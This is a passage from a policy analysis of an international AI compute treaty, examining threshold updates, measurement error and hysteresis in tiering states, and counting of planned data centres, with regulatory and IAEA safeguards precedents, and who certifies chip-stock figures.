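The summary of Miotti's draft says that the thresholds for banning and for regulating AI systems will both need to be lowered over time because of better algorithms. The articles recognise that dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources over time, but they say only that the parties will "update" the thresholds at the yearly review conference, without specifying that they will be lowered. They state no majority for a change and provide for no automatic change if the conference ends without agreement.

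The draft also commits the parties to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft doesn't specify how the agency would vote either.

Scher and colleagues are more specific. A technical body proposes changes, and its Director-General can alter the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change lasts 30 days. To keep it in force, the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, which at first means that both the United States and China must agree. Other parties have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its debates. (Whether a revision binds a state that objects to it is a separate legal question.)

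The draft allows changes in either direction, although the emergency power is better suited to tightening the threshold than loosening it. The technical body would also have good evidence, because it would test some models from the monitored training runs just below the ban. If models trained with the same amount of compute did better each year, it would know that efficiency was still growing and roughly how fast.

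The procedure is weakest when the Council disagrees. Suppose the Director-General cuts the ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 after a breakthrough in training methods. If either China or the United States withholds its approval, the old threshold returns after 30 days, and either country may be able to veto the cut even sooner. While algorithms improve, keeping the old threshold gradually loosens the limits in practice, so a government that wants looser limits needs only to withhold its approval.

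A treaty could reverse that default. The threshold for the top tier might fall by a quarter each year unless the council agreed to hold it, from 1 million H100-equivalents to 750,000 after one year and about 420,000 after three. A government that wanted to keep the threshold unchanged would then have to persuade the others. The rate of decline should be well below the estimated growth in efficiency, because any council member could bring rival neighbours under inspection by refusing, year after year, to hold the threshold. A slow decline limits that abuse but leaves part of the drift uncorrected.

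## Averaging periods and separate entry and exit thresholds

Measurement error can move a state between tiers repeatedly, even if its chip stock and the threshold stay the same. Suppose State K has 800,000 H100-equivalents, 20% below the example treaty's threshold of 1 million, and five annual reviews estimate its stock at 0.7, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.6 million. If each estimate determines its tier, State K moves up, down, up and down again, and resident inspectors twice set up rented offices and then leave.

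How often this happens depends on the size of the error. Suppose compute estimates have a log-normal error with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value as half of it, and about two thirds of estimates fall between the true value divided by 1.5 and the true value multiplied by 1.5. This factor is illustrative, but the uncertainty in converting power to chips, where a gigawatt could mean anything from 900,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, suggests it isn't extreme. State K's distance from the threshold, in standard deviations, is

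ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(1.5) = 0.223 ÷ 0.405 = 0.55

State K is measured as above the threshold whenever the error is more than 0.55 standard deviations too high, which happens in 29% of reviews because the error is normally distributed. If each review's error is independent, two successive reviews put State K on different sides of the threshold 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 41% of the time. With annual reviews, it would change tier about four times in ten years.

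### Two ways to stop the switching

One remedy is to move a state up only after two readings in a row above the threshold. The chance that a given pair of readings qualifies State K is then 0.29², or 8.5%. The treaty can also require two readings in a row below the threshold before a state moves down. Another remedy is to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold. If the exit threshold is 500,000, half the entry threshold, a state with a true stock of exactly 1 million is measured below the exit threshold in only 4.4% of reviews.

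Requiring repeated readings and setting a lower exit threshold are both forms of hysteresis, the first by duration and the second by level. Hysteresis here means that moving down a tier takes more than reversing the change that moved the state up. The table gives long-run averages for State K and for a state 25% above the entry threshold, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Changes of tier in ten reviews, State K | Time State K is wrongly in the top tier | Time the state 25% above is wrongly outside it |
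|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, one reading | 4.1 | 29% | 29% |
| Two readings in a row to move either way | 1.1 | 18% | 18% |
| Entry at 1 million, exit at 500,000 | 1.7 | 70% | 2% |
| One reading to enter, four in a row below 1 million to leave | 1.5 | 75% | under 1% |

The lower exit threshold greatly reduces switching, but it does not stop State K from entering the top tier by mistake. It also keeps State K there for longer, since a reading below 500,000 occurs only about once in eight reviews. However, a state that belongs in the tier hardly ever drops out because of one low estimate. Requiring two readings in both directions treats the two kinds of mistake equally. The lower exit threshold is better if wrongly releasing a state does much more harm than wrongly keeping one.

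### When errors persist

Successive errors are unlikely to be independent if the same body uses the same method every time. An analyst who overrates a chip's speed this year will probably overrate it next year. Satellites that miss a data centre in January may well miss it again in April. Smuggled chips absent from one quarter's customs records are usually absent from the next quarter's too.

If successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that two in a row put State K above the threshold is about 15%, compared with 8.5% for independent readings. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 23%, not much lower than the 29% for a single reading. Correlation also makes averaging less effective. If the treaty body averages the logarithms of four readings, State K's average is above the threshold 14% of the time with independent errors and 24% of the time if each pair of readings has a correlation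 of 0.5. Averaging a hundred such correlated readings would only reduce this to about 22%, because averaging can't remove an error that all the readings share.

Persistent errors make a state switch tiers less often. With a correlation of 0.5, State K's readings cross the threshold between successive reviews 28% of the time instead of 41%. But these errors can also keep a state in the wrong tier for years, so a low rate of switching doesn't show that the measurements are accurate.

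### What averaging costs when stocks grow

Averaging also delays the reclassification of a growing state, because the average includes older, lower figures. Suppose a stock doubles every d months and the treaty body averages it over the past W months. Integrating the growth curve over that window gives

average = current stock × (1 − 2^(−W/d)) ÷ (W ln 2 ÷ d)

The current stock therefore exceeds its average by the factor

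R = (W ln 2 ÷ d) ÷ (1 − 2^(−W/d))

When the average reaches the threshold, the stock itself is already R times the threshold. It has doubled log₂ R times since crossing, and each doubling takes d months, so

lag = d × log₂ R

With a 12-month window and a nine-month doubling time, R is 0.924 ÷ 0.603 = 1.53, and the lag is 9 × 0.616 = 5.5 months.

Doubling every nine months is close to the recent growth rate of the world's AI chips, whose combined peak speed rose 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count. The table also includes a hypothetical country that doubles its stock every four months, an eightfold increase each year.

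| Averaging window | Lag, doubling every 9 months | Stock when the average crosses | Lag, doubling every 4 months | Stock when the average crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.2 million | 2.7 months | 1.6 million |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 1.5 million | 5.0 months | 2.4 million |
| 36 months | 14.1 months | 3.0 million | 10.6 months | 6.3 million |

Faster growth shortens the lag because the most recent figures dominate the average, but the stock still grows more before the lag ends. With a 36-month window, a state reaches 3.0 or 6.3 times the threshold before its average crosses it. The 14-month lag is also long enough for a state to build a site for a million H100s, since Finke gives 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre.

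Drafters could compensate by lowering the threshold for the average. With a 12-month window and a nine-month doubling time, an average of about 650,000 corresponds to a current stock of 1 million. But this lower threshold would also put a state in the top tier if its stock had stayed at 700,000 for years and it had no plans to buy more.

Alternatively, the treaty body could fit a straight line to the logarithms of the last four readings and compare the line's latest point with the threshold. This removes the lag if growth is steady. But the fitted value depends heavily on the latest reading, so State K's fitted value would be above the threshold 26% of the time even if the errors were independent. That is almost as bad as a single reading, and much worse than the 14% for an ordinary average of the logarithms.

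Requiring two readings above the threshold delays reclassification by one to two review intervals, because a state waits up to one interval for the first reading and a full interval for the second. With yearly reviews, the delay is 12 to 24 months, during which a stock that doubles every nine months grows 2.5- to 6.3-fold. Quarterly reviews cut the delay to between three and six months, but readings taken so close together are more likely to share the same errors.

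### Platforms, banks and listed companies

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, uses both averaging and hysteresis by duration. Article 33, *Very large online platforms and very large online search engines*, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end a service's designation if it stays below that number for an uninterrupted year. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, even if they are far below the threshold, unless they are run by small companies. For example, SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA* gives an average of 221,338 monthly users over the previous six months for one of the software company's services.

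The threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, but the Commission must adjust it only if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%.

The European Commission's November 2025 evaluation, *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, counts 25 designations since April 2023 (23 platforms and two search engines) and one termination. It finds the threshold "well calibrated" but does not assess the one-year exit rule. One exit in two and a half years can't show whether the rule prevented any switching, because most of the designated services might have stayed above the threshold anyway.

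The evaluation contains better evidence about entry. The clothing retailer Shein opened its EU marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024, 2.4 times the threshold. The European Commission designated it two months later. Temu started in the EU in April 2023, was designated about a year later, and reported 93.7 million users by October 2024. Shein was far above the threshold before its duties began, although the Commission presents both cases as evidence that the process is fast, and by the standards of regulation it is. Growth probably doesn't account for all of Shein's 108 million users, since it already had customers in several member states when it became a marketplace. A country could similarly jump past a threshold by opening one very large data centre.

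American bank regulators use an average for entry but check individual quarters for exit. eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations* gives the rules as of July 2026. A US bank holding company enters Category III, one of four categories for large banks, if its average assets are $250 billion or more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* specify an average over the four most recent quarters. To leave because its assets have fallen, the company must be below $250 billion in each of the four most recent quarters.

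Suppose a bank has assets of $240 billion in three quarters and $290 billion in the fourth. Its average is $252.5 billion, so it enters Category III. Even if its assets immediately fall back to $240 billion, that one unusual quarter keeps it in the category for a year. A bank with three quarters at $240 billion and one at $255 billion averages less than $244 billion. It would not enter the category, but if it were already there, it would have to stay.

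A bank with at least $100 billion in assets can also enter Category III through any of three other measures, such as $75 billion in nonbank assets. To leave, it generally has to be below the limits on all four measures in all four quarters, unless its total assets stay below $100 billion for that long. A treaty could likewise move a state up when one indicator is high, and down only after all of them have stayed low. It would also need a rule for missing data, because otherwise a state that had just joined could avoid classification for a year. *Definitions*, the parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations for banks under another federal regulator, uses the average of whatever quarters a bank has reported if there are fewer than four.

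The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, uses separate entry and exit thresholds to classify listed companies. A company generally becomes a "large accelerated filer", with the earliest reporting deadlines, when outside investors hold shares worth at least $700 million. It leaves that class when the value falls below $560 million, which is 80% of the entry threshold. The gap keeps small fluctuations in share value from repeatedly changing a company's class. The exit threshold was $500 million until the SEC raised it in 2020.

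An exit threshold at 80% of the entry threshold would give little protection against errors in measuring a compute stock. Share prices are public, so most movements in the SEC's measure are real changes in market value. If compute estimates have errors of a factor of 1.5 and a state's true stock is exactly at the entry threshold, its estimate will fall below 80% of that threshold in 29% of reviews. An exit at 50% reduces this to 4.4%. If inspectors could cut the error to a factor of 1.2, an exit at about 73% would give the same protection. Drafters should therefore estimate the measurement error before choosing the gap between the two thresholds.

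In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing its separate entry and exit thresholds with a single threshold of $2 billion. A company would enter the class after two consecutive years above the threshold and leave after two consecutive years below it. Each year's figure would use the average share price over ten trading days instead of a single day's price. The SEC thinks this would be simpler and give earlier notice of a change. In its example, a company worth $1.9 billion, $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion in successive years never enters the class. If the third figure is $2.5 billion instead, the company enters that year and has to stay for at least two years.

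The SEC acknowledges that investors would wait longer for full disclosure from a company that had just grown, but accepts this to reduce costs for companies and encourage more of them to list. The proposal was still not final in October 2026, and Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* describes comments on the cost of the rules and the loss of investor protection.

The United Nations uses much longer averages to divide its budget among members. Its scale for 2025 to 2027 averages estimates of national income over base periods of three and six years. Long averages lag only slightly behind current values when the indicator grows slowly. If an economy grows 5% a year, its current income is only about 15% above its six-year average. The United Nations Committee on Contributions also sees advantages in keeping the same base period for as long as possible. Otherwise, countries whose incomes had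 just risen would have reason to argue for a longer period, and those whose incomes had just fallen for a shorter one. The UN recommends removing a country from its list of least developed countries only after the country meets the graduation criteria at two consecutive reviews, which are held every three years.

The next table applies these entry rules to a chip stock that doubles every nine months. It gives ranges because a state may cross the threshold just before or just after a measurement.

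| Entry rule | Time from crossing to a qualifying measurement | Stock at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: six-month average, published twice a year | 3 to 9 months | 1.2 to 2.0 million |
| US banks: average of four quarterly figures | 4 to 7 months | 1.4 to 1.7 million |
| SEC's current rule: one day a year | 0 to 12 months | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| SEC's proposal: two yearly figures in a row | 12 to 24 months | 2.5 to 6.3 million |
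| UN budget, shorter base period: three-year average, updated every three years | 14 to 50 months | 3 to 47 million |

The bank rule averages over a longer period than the Digital Services Act but can be faster, because banks report twice as often. The UN method in the last row makes sense for national income but not for a stock of chips.

### Noisy data and fast growth

Long averages and repeated readings work best for indicators that are noisy but change slowly, provided that much of the error is independent from one reading to the next. An exit threshold set below the entry threshold works better for indicators that grow fast, because it prevents states from switching back and forth between tiers without delaying their move up.

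Fast growth also makes switching less of a problem. With errors of a factor of 1.5, estimates are most likely to put a state on the wrong side of the threshold when its stock is between about 670,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A stock that doubles every nine months passes through that range in about ten and a half months, and one that doubles every four months does so in less than five. Repeated switching is therefore mainly a problem for states whose stocks have levelled off. It would be more common if the treaty defined its threshold as a share of the world's chips, because a state whose stock grew at the same rate as the world's could stay near the threshold for years.

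For the example treaty, this suggests measuring often, averaging over no more than about six months and, if states can move down at all, setting the exit threshold at around half the entry threshold. But more frequent measurements create more chances for error. If State K moved up after any single quarterly reading above the threshold, it would have a 75% chance of entering the top tier by mistake within a year, assuming errors are independent.

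Using two estimators in the same quarter would reduce the risk of mistaken entry without waiting for another reading. One team could count chips from sales and customs records while another estimated the stock from electricity use. If entry required both estimates to exceed the threshold, and their errors were independent, State K's chance of entering by mistake within a year would fall to about 30%. If a state's true stock was 25% above the threshold, both estimates would exceed it only half the time at first. If the stock doubled over the next nine months, both would exceed it about 98% of the time.

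State K could still enter the top tier by mistake and then stay there for years, because its readings would rarely fall below 500,000. To prevent this, the treaty could also release any state that both estimators put below the entry threshold for four quarters in a row.

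## Counting capacity that is planned or under construction

A rule that counts only working chips can reclassify a country too late, even if every measurement is right. Suppose a country with almost no AI chips switches on a site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the example treaty averages stocks over six months, the country's average reaches the threshold of 1 million after five months. At 40% utilization and 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 10^27 operations, the loosest of the proposed limits on a training run, in about 24 days. A developer could therefore finish six such runs before the country changed tier.

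Drafters can reduce this delay with a forward-looking trigger, a criterion that counts capacity planned, ordered or under construction. How much warning it gives depends on building times. Finke, citing Epoch AI, gives 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site and about four months for the fastest completed frontier data centre. At those speeds, a trigger at the start of construction should give about a year's notice of a single site big enough to put a country in the top tier, but might give less notice of several smaller sites. Liang finds that the 60 or so largest sites average about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, so a country could reach the threshold by building five average ones at the same time.

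Finke uses these building times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty that limits AI. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities. The parties would need time to stay ahead of it, so he recommends four months' notice. He also warns that building times could shorten, so drafters can't assume that today's fastest time will remain the minimum.

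### From the chip order to the training run

Several events in a data-centre project could serve as triggers, although they do not always occur in the order below. The last column contains rough judgements, not measured cancellation rates.

| Event | Who knows | Visibility to outsiders | Chance that it comes to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | buyer, seller and manufacturer | low, unless a company announces it | moderate: the buyer can postpone it or send the chips elsewhere |
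| Export licence | exporter and its government | low | moderate: it allows a shipment but doesn't require one |
| Building permit | developer and local authority | high where permits are public | moderate: the developer may lack money or power |
| Grid connection | developer and electricity company | medium | high for an application, lower for a paid agreement |
| Construction | developer, builders and neighbours | high for large sites | fairly low, but the building may have another use |
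| Energization (switching on the power) | operator and electricity company | medium | low, but the chips may arrive later |
| Start of a training run | developer and perhaps the cloud operator | very low | low: a failed run still shows that the capacity exists |

A treaty that relied on export licences would mainly cover countries that buy their chips abroad legally. Licences look convenient because a government has to issue them, but China needs no foreign licence for chips from its own factories, and smuggled chips are shipped without one.

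Applications for grid connections are a poor basis for counting planned capacity, because a developer that hasn't settled on a location may apply to several electricity companies and build only one data centre. A signed agreement with a large deposit is better evidence, since the developer loses money if it withdraws.

Construction is the earliest event that other countries can check without anyone's cooperation, since large sites are visible in satellite images. The images can't show what a half-finished building will contain. The start of a training run would resolve that uncertainty, but by then nearly all of the warning time is gone, and the developer may be the only one who knows the run has begun.

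A treaty body that uses more than one of these events must also avoid counting a project twice, because an order for 100,000 chips, a building permit and a 100-megawatt grid connection may all belong to the same data centre. New chips may also replace old ones instead of adding to them. Plans often give only the site's power, which is even harder to convert into computing capacity before anyone has chosen the chips.

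### The nuclear rule for small quantities

The closest precedent comes from nuclear safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Every state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A state with little or no nuclear activity can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) gives the limits within which a state must stay:

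- 1 kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium
- 10 tonnes in total of natural uranium and of depleted uranium with an enrichment above 0.5%
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium with an enrichment of 0.5% or less
- 20 tonnes of thorium

Enrichment is the share of the uranium made up of the isotopes useful for bombs and most reactors. For the 1-kilogram limit, uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. Ten kilograms enriched to 90% count as 9 kilograms, while 10 kilograms enriched to 5% count as 0.125 kilograms. The formula puts different enrichments on one scale, as the conversion ratios do for different chips. Exceeding the limit for one type of material is enough to end the protocol.

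The quantity limits alone would give little warning of a new reactor, so the protocol has a second condition, on nuclear facilities. The IAEA changed this condition and several other terms in 2005.

| | Original text, 1974 | Revised text, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol stops operating when the state | has nuclear material in a facility | decides to build a facility or authorises its construction |
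| The state must give notice | at least 180 days before nuclear material enters the facility | as soon as it takes the decision |
| Initial report on all nuclear material | suspended | required |
| Inspections | suspended | ad hoc and special inspections allowed |

Under the original text, a government could build most of a reactor before it had to tell the IAEA. The IAEA also had to trust states to stay within the quantity limits, because a state didn't have to report what it had at the start and the IAEA couldn't send inspectors to check that it still qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors recognised the original protocol as a weakness in the safeguards system and approved the revision.

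The protocol is a close precedent because it ends automatically. Once a state no longer qualifies, the suspended procedures apply again. The IAEA informs the state and asks it to formally rescind the protocol in an exchange of letters, but the protocol stops operating even if the state doesn't agree. The IAEA's status list, *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), includes one such case, in which Syria's protocol had terminated but Syria had not rescinded it two years after the letter on the subject.

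The United Arab Emirates took 11 days to rescind its protocol, from 26 August to 6 September 2021. Its first power reactor had started up a year earlier, so under the original text the protocol should already have stopped operating. Among the 11 listed states that had rescinded their protocols, the median time from the letter to the rescission was about two months, but Ghana took more than five years. These delays would matter a great deal if the heavier duties applied only after the paperwork was complete.

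The transition to the revised text was the weak point, because each state had to accept the change by letter. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had operative protocols based on the revised text and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported that the number on the original text had fallen to 11 by the end of the year. The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for states still on the original text, so it won't say whether their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

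Most of them have little nuclear activity, but Saudi Arabia was a more serious case. It wanted nuclear energy and had not accepted the revised text by September 2023, when its energy minister announced that it would rescind the protocol (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024). It did so between July 2024 and June 2025, nearly two decades after the Board revised the text. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore include the forward-looking trigger from the start, because the states it would affect most have the least reason to accept it later.

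A state also doesn't have to negotiate new obligations when it decides to build a reactor, because it accepted the full safeguards agreement when it joined and the protocol only suspends part of it. An AI treaty could likewise have every party accept the top-tier duties at the outset and suspend them for states in the lower tiers.

The trigger used for reactors is harder to apply to data centres. A reactor usually takes years to build and needs a national licence, so there is an identifiable decision and plenty of time before the reactor is finished. A company can decide to build a data centre without asking the national government, and may finish it in months. Reactors are also rare enough for a treaty to count every one, but counting every planned data centre would catch almost every country. A treaty would therefore need to set a minimum size for data centres and treat a specific date,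 such as that of the building permit, as the date of the decision.

### When does a government know?

The EU AI Act can require a developer to give notice before a model reaches the compute threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute condition for systemic risk, or after it "becomes known" that the model will meet it. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its third day, but the developer can calculate this before the run starts. The notification begins a procedure in which the developer can argue against the classification.

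This works reasonably well for a developer because it plans its own training runs, but a state's knowledge is more scattered. An electricity company may know about a grid connection, a town council about a permit and a cloud operator about a chip order, while the foreign ministry truthfully says it knows nothing. Drafters could list the documents that count as knowledge, such as a building permit or a signed grid agreement above a certain size, and require governments to collect them. The two weeks would then run from the date of the document.

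### Three ways to count a plan

Under full counting, a planned chip counts as much as a working one. Probability-weighted counting multiplies each project's capacity by the chance that the project will be completed. Under a two-step rule, planned capacity triggers reporting and working capacity triggers the full duties. The two states below are invented and have one project each.

| | State L | State M |
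|---|---|---|
| Working stock | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Planned addition | 1 million | 150,000 |
| Chance of completion | 25% | 60% |
| Full count | 1.8 million | 1.05 million |
| Probability-weighted count | 1.05 million | 990,000 |
| Result under a two-step rule | reports now, changes tier if the project is completed | reports now, changes tier if the project is completed |

Full counting moves both states to a higher tier immediately. It gives the most warning and needs no forecast, but State L has a 75% chance of receiving resident inspectors for a site that is never built. Companies also announce projects to attract investors, and overoptimistic announcements could move a country to a higher tier. Governments would respond by discouraging announcements, which would make plans harder to see.

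Full counting causes less trouble under the small quantities protocol than in the example treaty because the protocol's duties depend partly on what the state has. A state that has just decided to build its first reactor must provide early design information, but it has no reactor fuel for inspectors to measure. In the example treaty, the duty to host resident inspectors is the same whether the chips are running or on order.

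Probability weighting moves State L to the higher tier and leaves State M where it is, although State M is more than twice as likely to reach the threshold. This happens because the weighted count measures the expected size of the stock, not the chance of reaching the threshold. That could be defensible if the danger grows with size, since State L would have 1.8 million H100-equivalents if its project succeeded. But the result is sensitive to the probability estimate. If the estimated chance for State L fell from 25% to 15%, its weighted count would be 950,000 and it would stay in the lower tier, so its government would argue for the lower estimate.

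The treaty could replace individual estimates with fixed weights for each stage, such as 10% for a permit and 70% for a building under construction. This would end the argument over each project, but someone would have to calibrate the weights using past projects. Weights that were right during an investment boom might be badly wrong after it.

A two-step rule seems the best of the three. Each state would start reporting when its working and planned capacity together passed 1 million. It would give the location, expected power, intended chips and completion date of each project, and inspectors could visit the sites during construction. If State L's project failed, it would have lost some staff time. Because this burden is small, a government would also have less reason to hide a plan than under full counting.

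The second step must not bring back the delay that the first was meant to remove. When a declared site begins operating, the increase in capacity is real and its size is roughly known, so it shouldn't be treated as a possible measurement error. The treaty body could add the site's full capacity to the state's average on the day the site is powered on, once someone had confirmed that the chips were there. Slow preparations, such as finding premises and arranging visas for inspectors, could begin when construction does.

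### Cancelled, divided and secret projects

A state that has reported a project will want to stop reporting it if the developer gives up. But a government could also declare a project cancelled and let the developer finish it quietly. The IAEA has a comparable problem with closed sites in states that have accepted its additional protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. These states must keep declaring a closed site until the IAEA has confirmed that the essential equipment has been removed or made unusable. An AI treaty could similarly keep a cancelled data centre on the register until inspectors had seen that it had no chips and no large power supply. An empty hall with a working 500-megawatt connection would stay on the register, because a developer could quickly fill it with chips.

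Splitting a project into smaller ones doesn't change the national total, but it can keep each one below the minimum size for reporting. If states report only projects above 50 megawatts, ten 45-megawatt projects could add about 450,000 H100-equivalents unreported. The small quantities protocol addresses this problem for imports. A state must notify the IAEA before importing one effective kilogram, a unit that adjusts for the type of material, whether in one shipment or several over a year or less. A buyer could spread the shipments over a longer period, but the limits on total holdings would still apply. An AI treaty could add up all the projects of the same ultimate owner over a year, and set the minimum size at about 10 megawatts so that satellites can find most of what a state fails to report.

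Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to reporting plans than to reporting working chips. A competitor that learns of a large chip order a year early can outbid the buyer for electricity or guess when the buyer's next model will appear. IAEA safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), prohibit the agency from passing on what it learns through safeguards. The Board and staff may see specific information only as far as their safeguards work requires. The Board can publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards, but publishing anything more also requires the agreement of every state directly concerned.

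An AI treaty could follow this model by giving project details to the treaty body and only national totals to the other parties. A total reveals little about any one company in a country with dozens of developers, but it nearly discloses a company's building plans if that company is building almost everything. For such a country, the treaty body could publish a range or state only that the country's working and planned capacity had passed the reporting threshold.

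## Who certifies the data

Before a treaty can move a state to another tier, somebody has to produce a figure, check it, declare it valid for classification and compare it with the threshold. If one agency did all four, it would be checking its own work, and it would know which tier each possible figure led to before settling on one. Drafters may still want a single agency, since each step would need the same records and experts.

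Suppose agency staff find that a country's AI data centres draw 1.05 gigawatts. If they assume 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the country has the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s and enters the example treaty's top tier. If they assume 1.1 kilowatts, it has about 955,000 and stays below it. Both assumptions are defensible, so an official who wants a particular result can get it without falsifying anything. A powerful member might want to protect an ally, and the agency might want more top-tier states because each one needs resident inspectors and so increases its budget. If the state complained, the staff who chose the assumption would also judge the complaint.

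It seems better to let the state produce the figure, since it has the most information, and to have inspectors check it. A small board that takes no measurements would then certify the result, checking only whether the inspectors followed the method in the treaty's annex and explained any discrepancies. The secretariat would compare the certified figure with the threshold, which should be a clerical job. Each handover takes time, so the board should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the inspectors' figure counts as certified.

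Some figures need less scrutiny than others. A government that declares 1.2 million H100-equivalents places itself in the top tier, and it has little reason to exaggerate unless that tier brings prestige or a seat on a council. The board could certify its figure almost at once, and inspectors could spend their time on governments that declare 900,000 and so stay out of that tier.

### Possible certifiers

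Drafters have at least six candidates for checking or certifying the data. The speeds and biases in the table are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Access it needs | Speed | Likely bias | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | its companies' records | weeks | too low, if the higher tier is a burden | yearly data reports under the Montreal Protocol |
| Experts from other states | records and site visits | months | too high for rivals, too low for allies | American and Russian inspections under START I |
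| International agency with inspectors | sites, seals and cameras | weeks, once inspectors are in place | caution towards powerful members | IAEA |
| Network of national AI institutes | models, often including secret details | weeks | leniency towards home developers | joint British and American model tests |
| Independent research body | public data and whatever companies allow | days to months | depends on its funders and on who grants access | Epoch AI's chip counts |
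| Chipmakers, through sales records | orders and deliveries | about a month | misses smuggling and resale | exporters' monthly reports under the American chip rule |

Experts from other states have the strongest motive to find hidden chips. Scher and colleagues note that under START I, a nuclear arms treaty, the two sides made hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Such mutual inspection works between two rivals who each have something to inspect. In a treaty with a hundred parties, most governments couldn't send a team anywhere, and the few that could would choose whom to examine closely. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change dealt with this by having teams of experts from several countries review each rich country's emissions figures.

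An international agency takes longer to build but treats states more evenly. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. This means its inspectors don't have to start from nothing at each visit. An AI agency would need similar equipment in data centres before it could produce reliable figures quickly.

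A research body can publish an unwelcome figure without a government's permission, but it has no right to inspect facilities. Chipmakers know what they shipped and to whom, but they depend on the buyers for revenue. Neither should have the final say, though both can show that a state's declaration is wrong. For compute, an agency with inspectors seems best placed to check the data. It would start with the state's declaration and test it mainly against the chipmakers' records.

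### The powers of AI bodies, proposed and existing

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would give its technical body much of the data needed for a national count. Each party must submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of each cluster's chips. The technical body also approves each transfer of chips on 14 days' notice, coordinates the tracking of new chips from the factory to the data centre, and can require tests of models the parties declare.

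The parties carry out the inspections, using the technical body's standards. The United States and China also each run their own verification, and the technical body must give them everything it receives or generates. This duplication costs money, but it means that neither country has to trust the technical body's calculations.

Under this draft, nobody certifies a country's total, because no duty depends on it. If drafters added an automatic tier rule, they would have to change the Executive Council's powers so that no member could veto a certificate. As drafted, any member can veto the technical body's decisions, and a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice) requires the Council's consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory or reject an inconvenient figure. Without the change, governments would in effect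 decide the tier by voting on the figure.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states whose governments comply with international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This certification would be a judgement about regulation rather than a measurement, but it comes closer than most AI proposals to a formal certificate for a country.

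Existing bodies have much weaker powers. The United Nations General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research in a yearly report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it can't demand a chip register or test a model. A government could cite the report when arguing about thresholds, but the panel has no role in determining any country's figures.

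The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as its ten founding members called it in November 2024, lets public testing bodies share methods and run joint exercises. Cooperation is voluntary, and China was not a founding member. Scholefield and colleagues reported in early 2025 that China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. A treaty that relied on the network would have to bring in a Chinese counterpart and give all the institutes a legal right of access.

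The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts has a more useful power. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate and classify the model, but doesn't have to. A treaty could let a similar panel order a check of a state's figure within a fixed time, which would help if inspectors were reluctant to question a powerful government.

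### Reconciling the evidence on chips

Nuclear inspectors account for material by taking the opening stock, adding what arrives, subtracting what leaves, and comparing the result with what they find. The same method works for chips. The treaty counts chips where they are located. The numbers for State N are invented.

1. Declared chips. State N declares 930,000 H100-equivalents, which would keep it out of the top tier.
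2. Sales records. Chipmakers and customs offices have recorded deliveries of 1.2 million. State N has export papers for 80,000 of these and destruction certificates for 40,000, which leaves 1.08 million.
3. Power use. The country's AI data centres draw 1 gigawatt. Converting power to chips is so imprecise that this fits both earlier figures and doesn't settle anything.
4. Satellite images. Analysts find one large site that isn't in the declaration, with cooling equipment for about 100 megawatts. If it is an AI data centre, it probably holds around 100,000 H100-equivalents.
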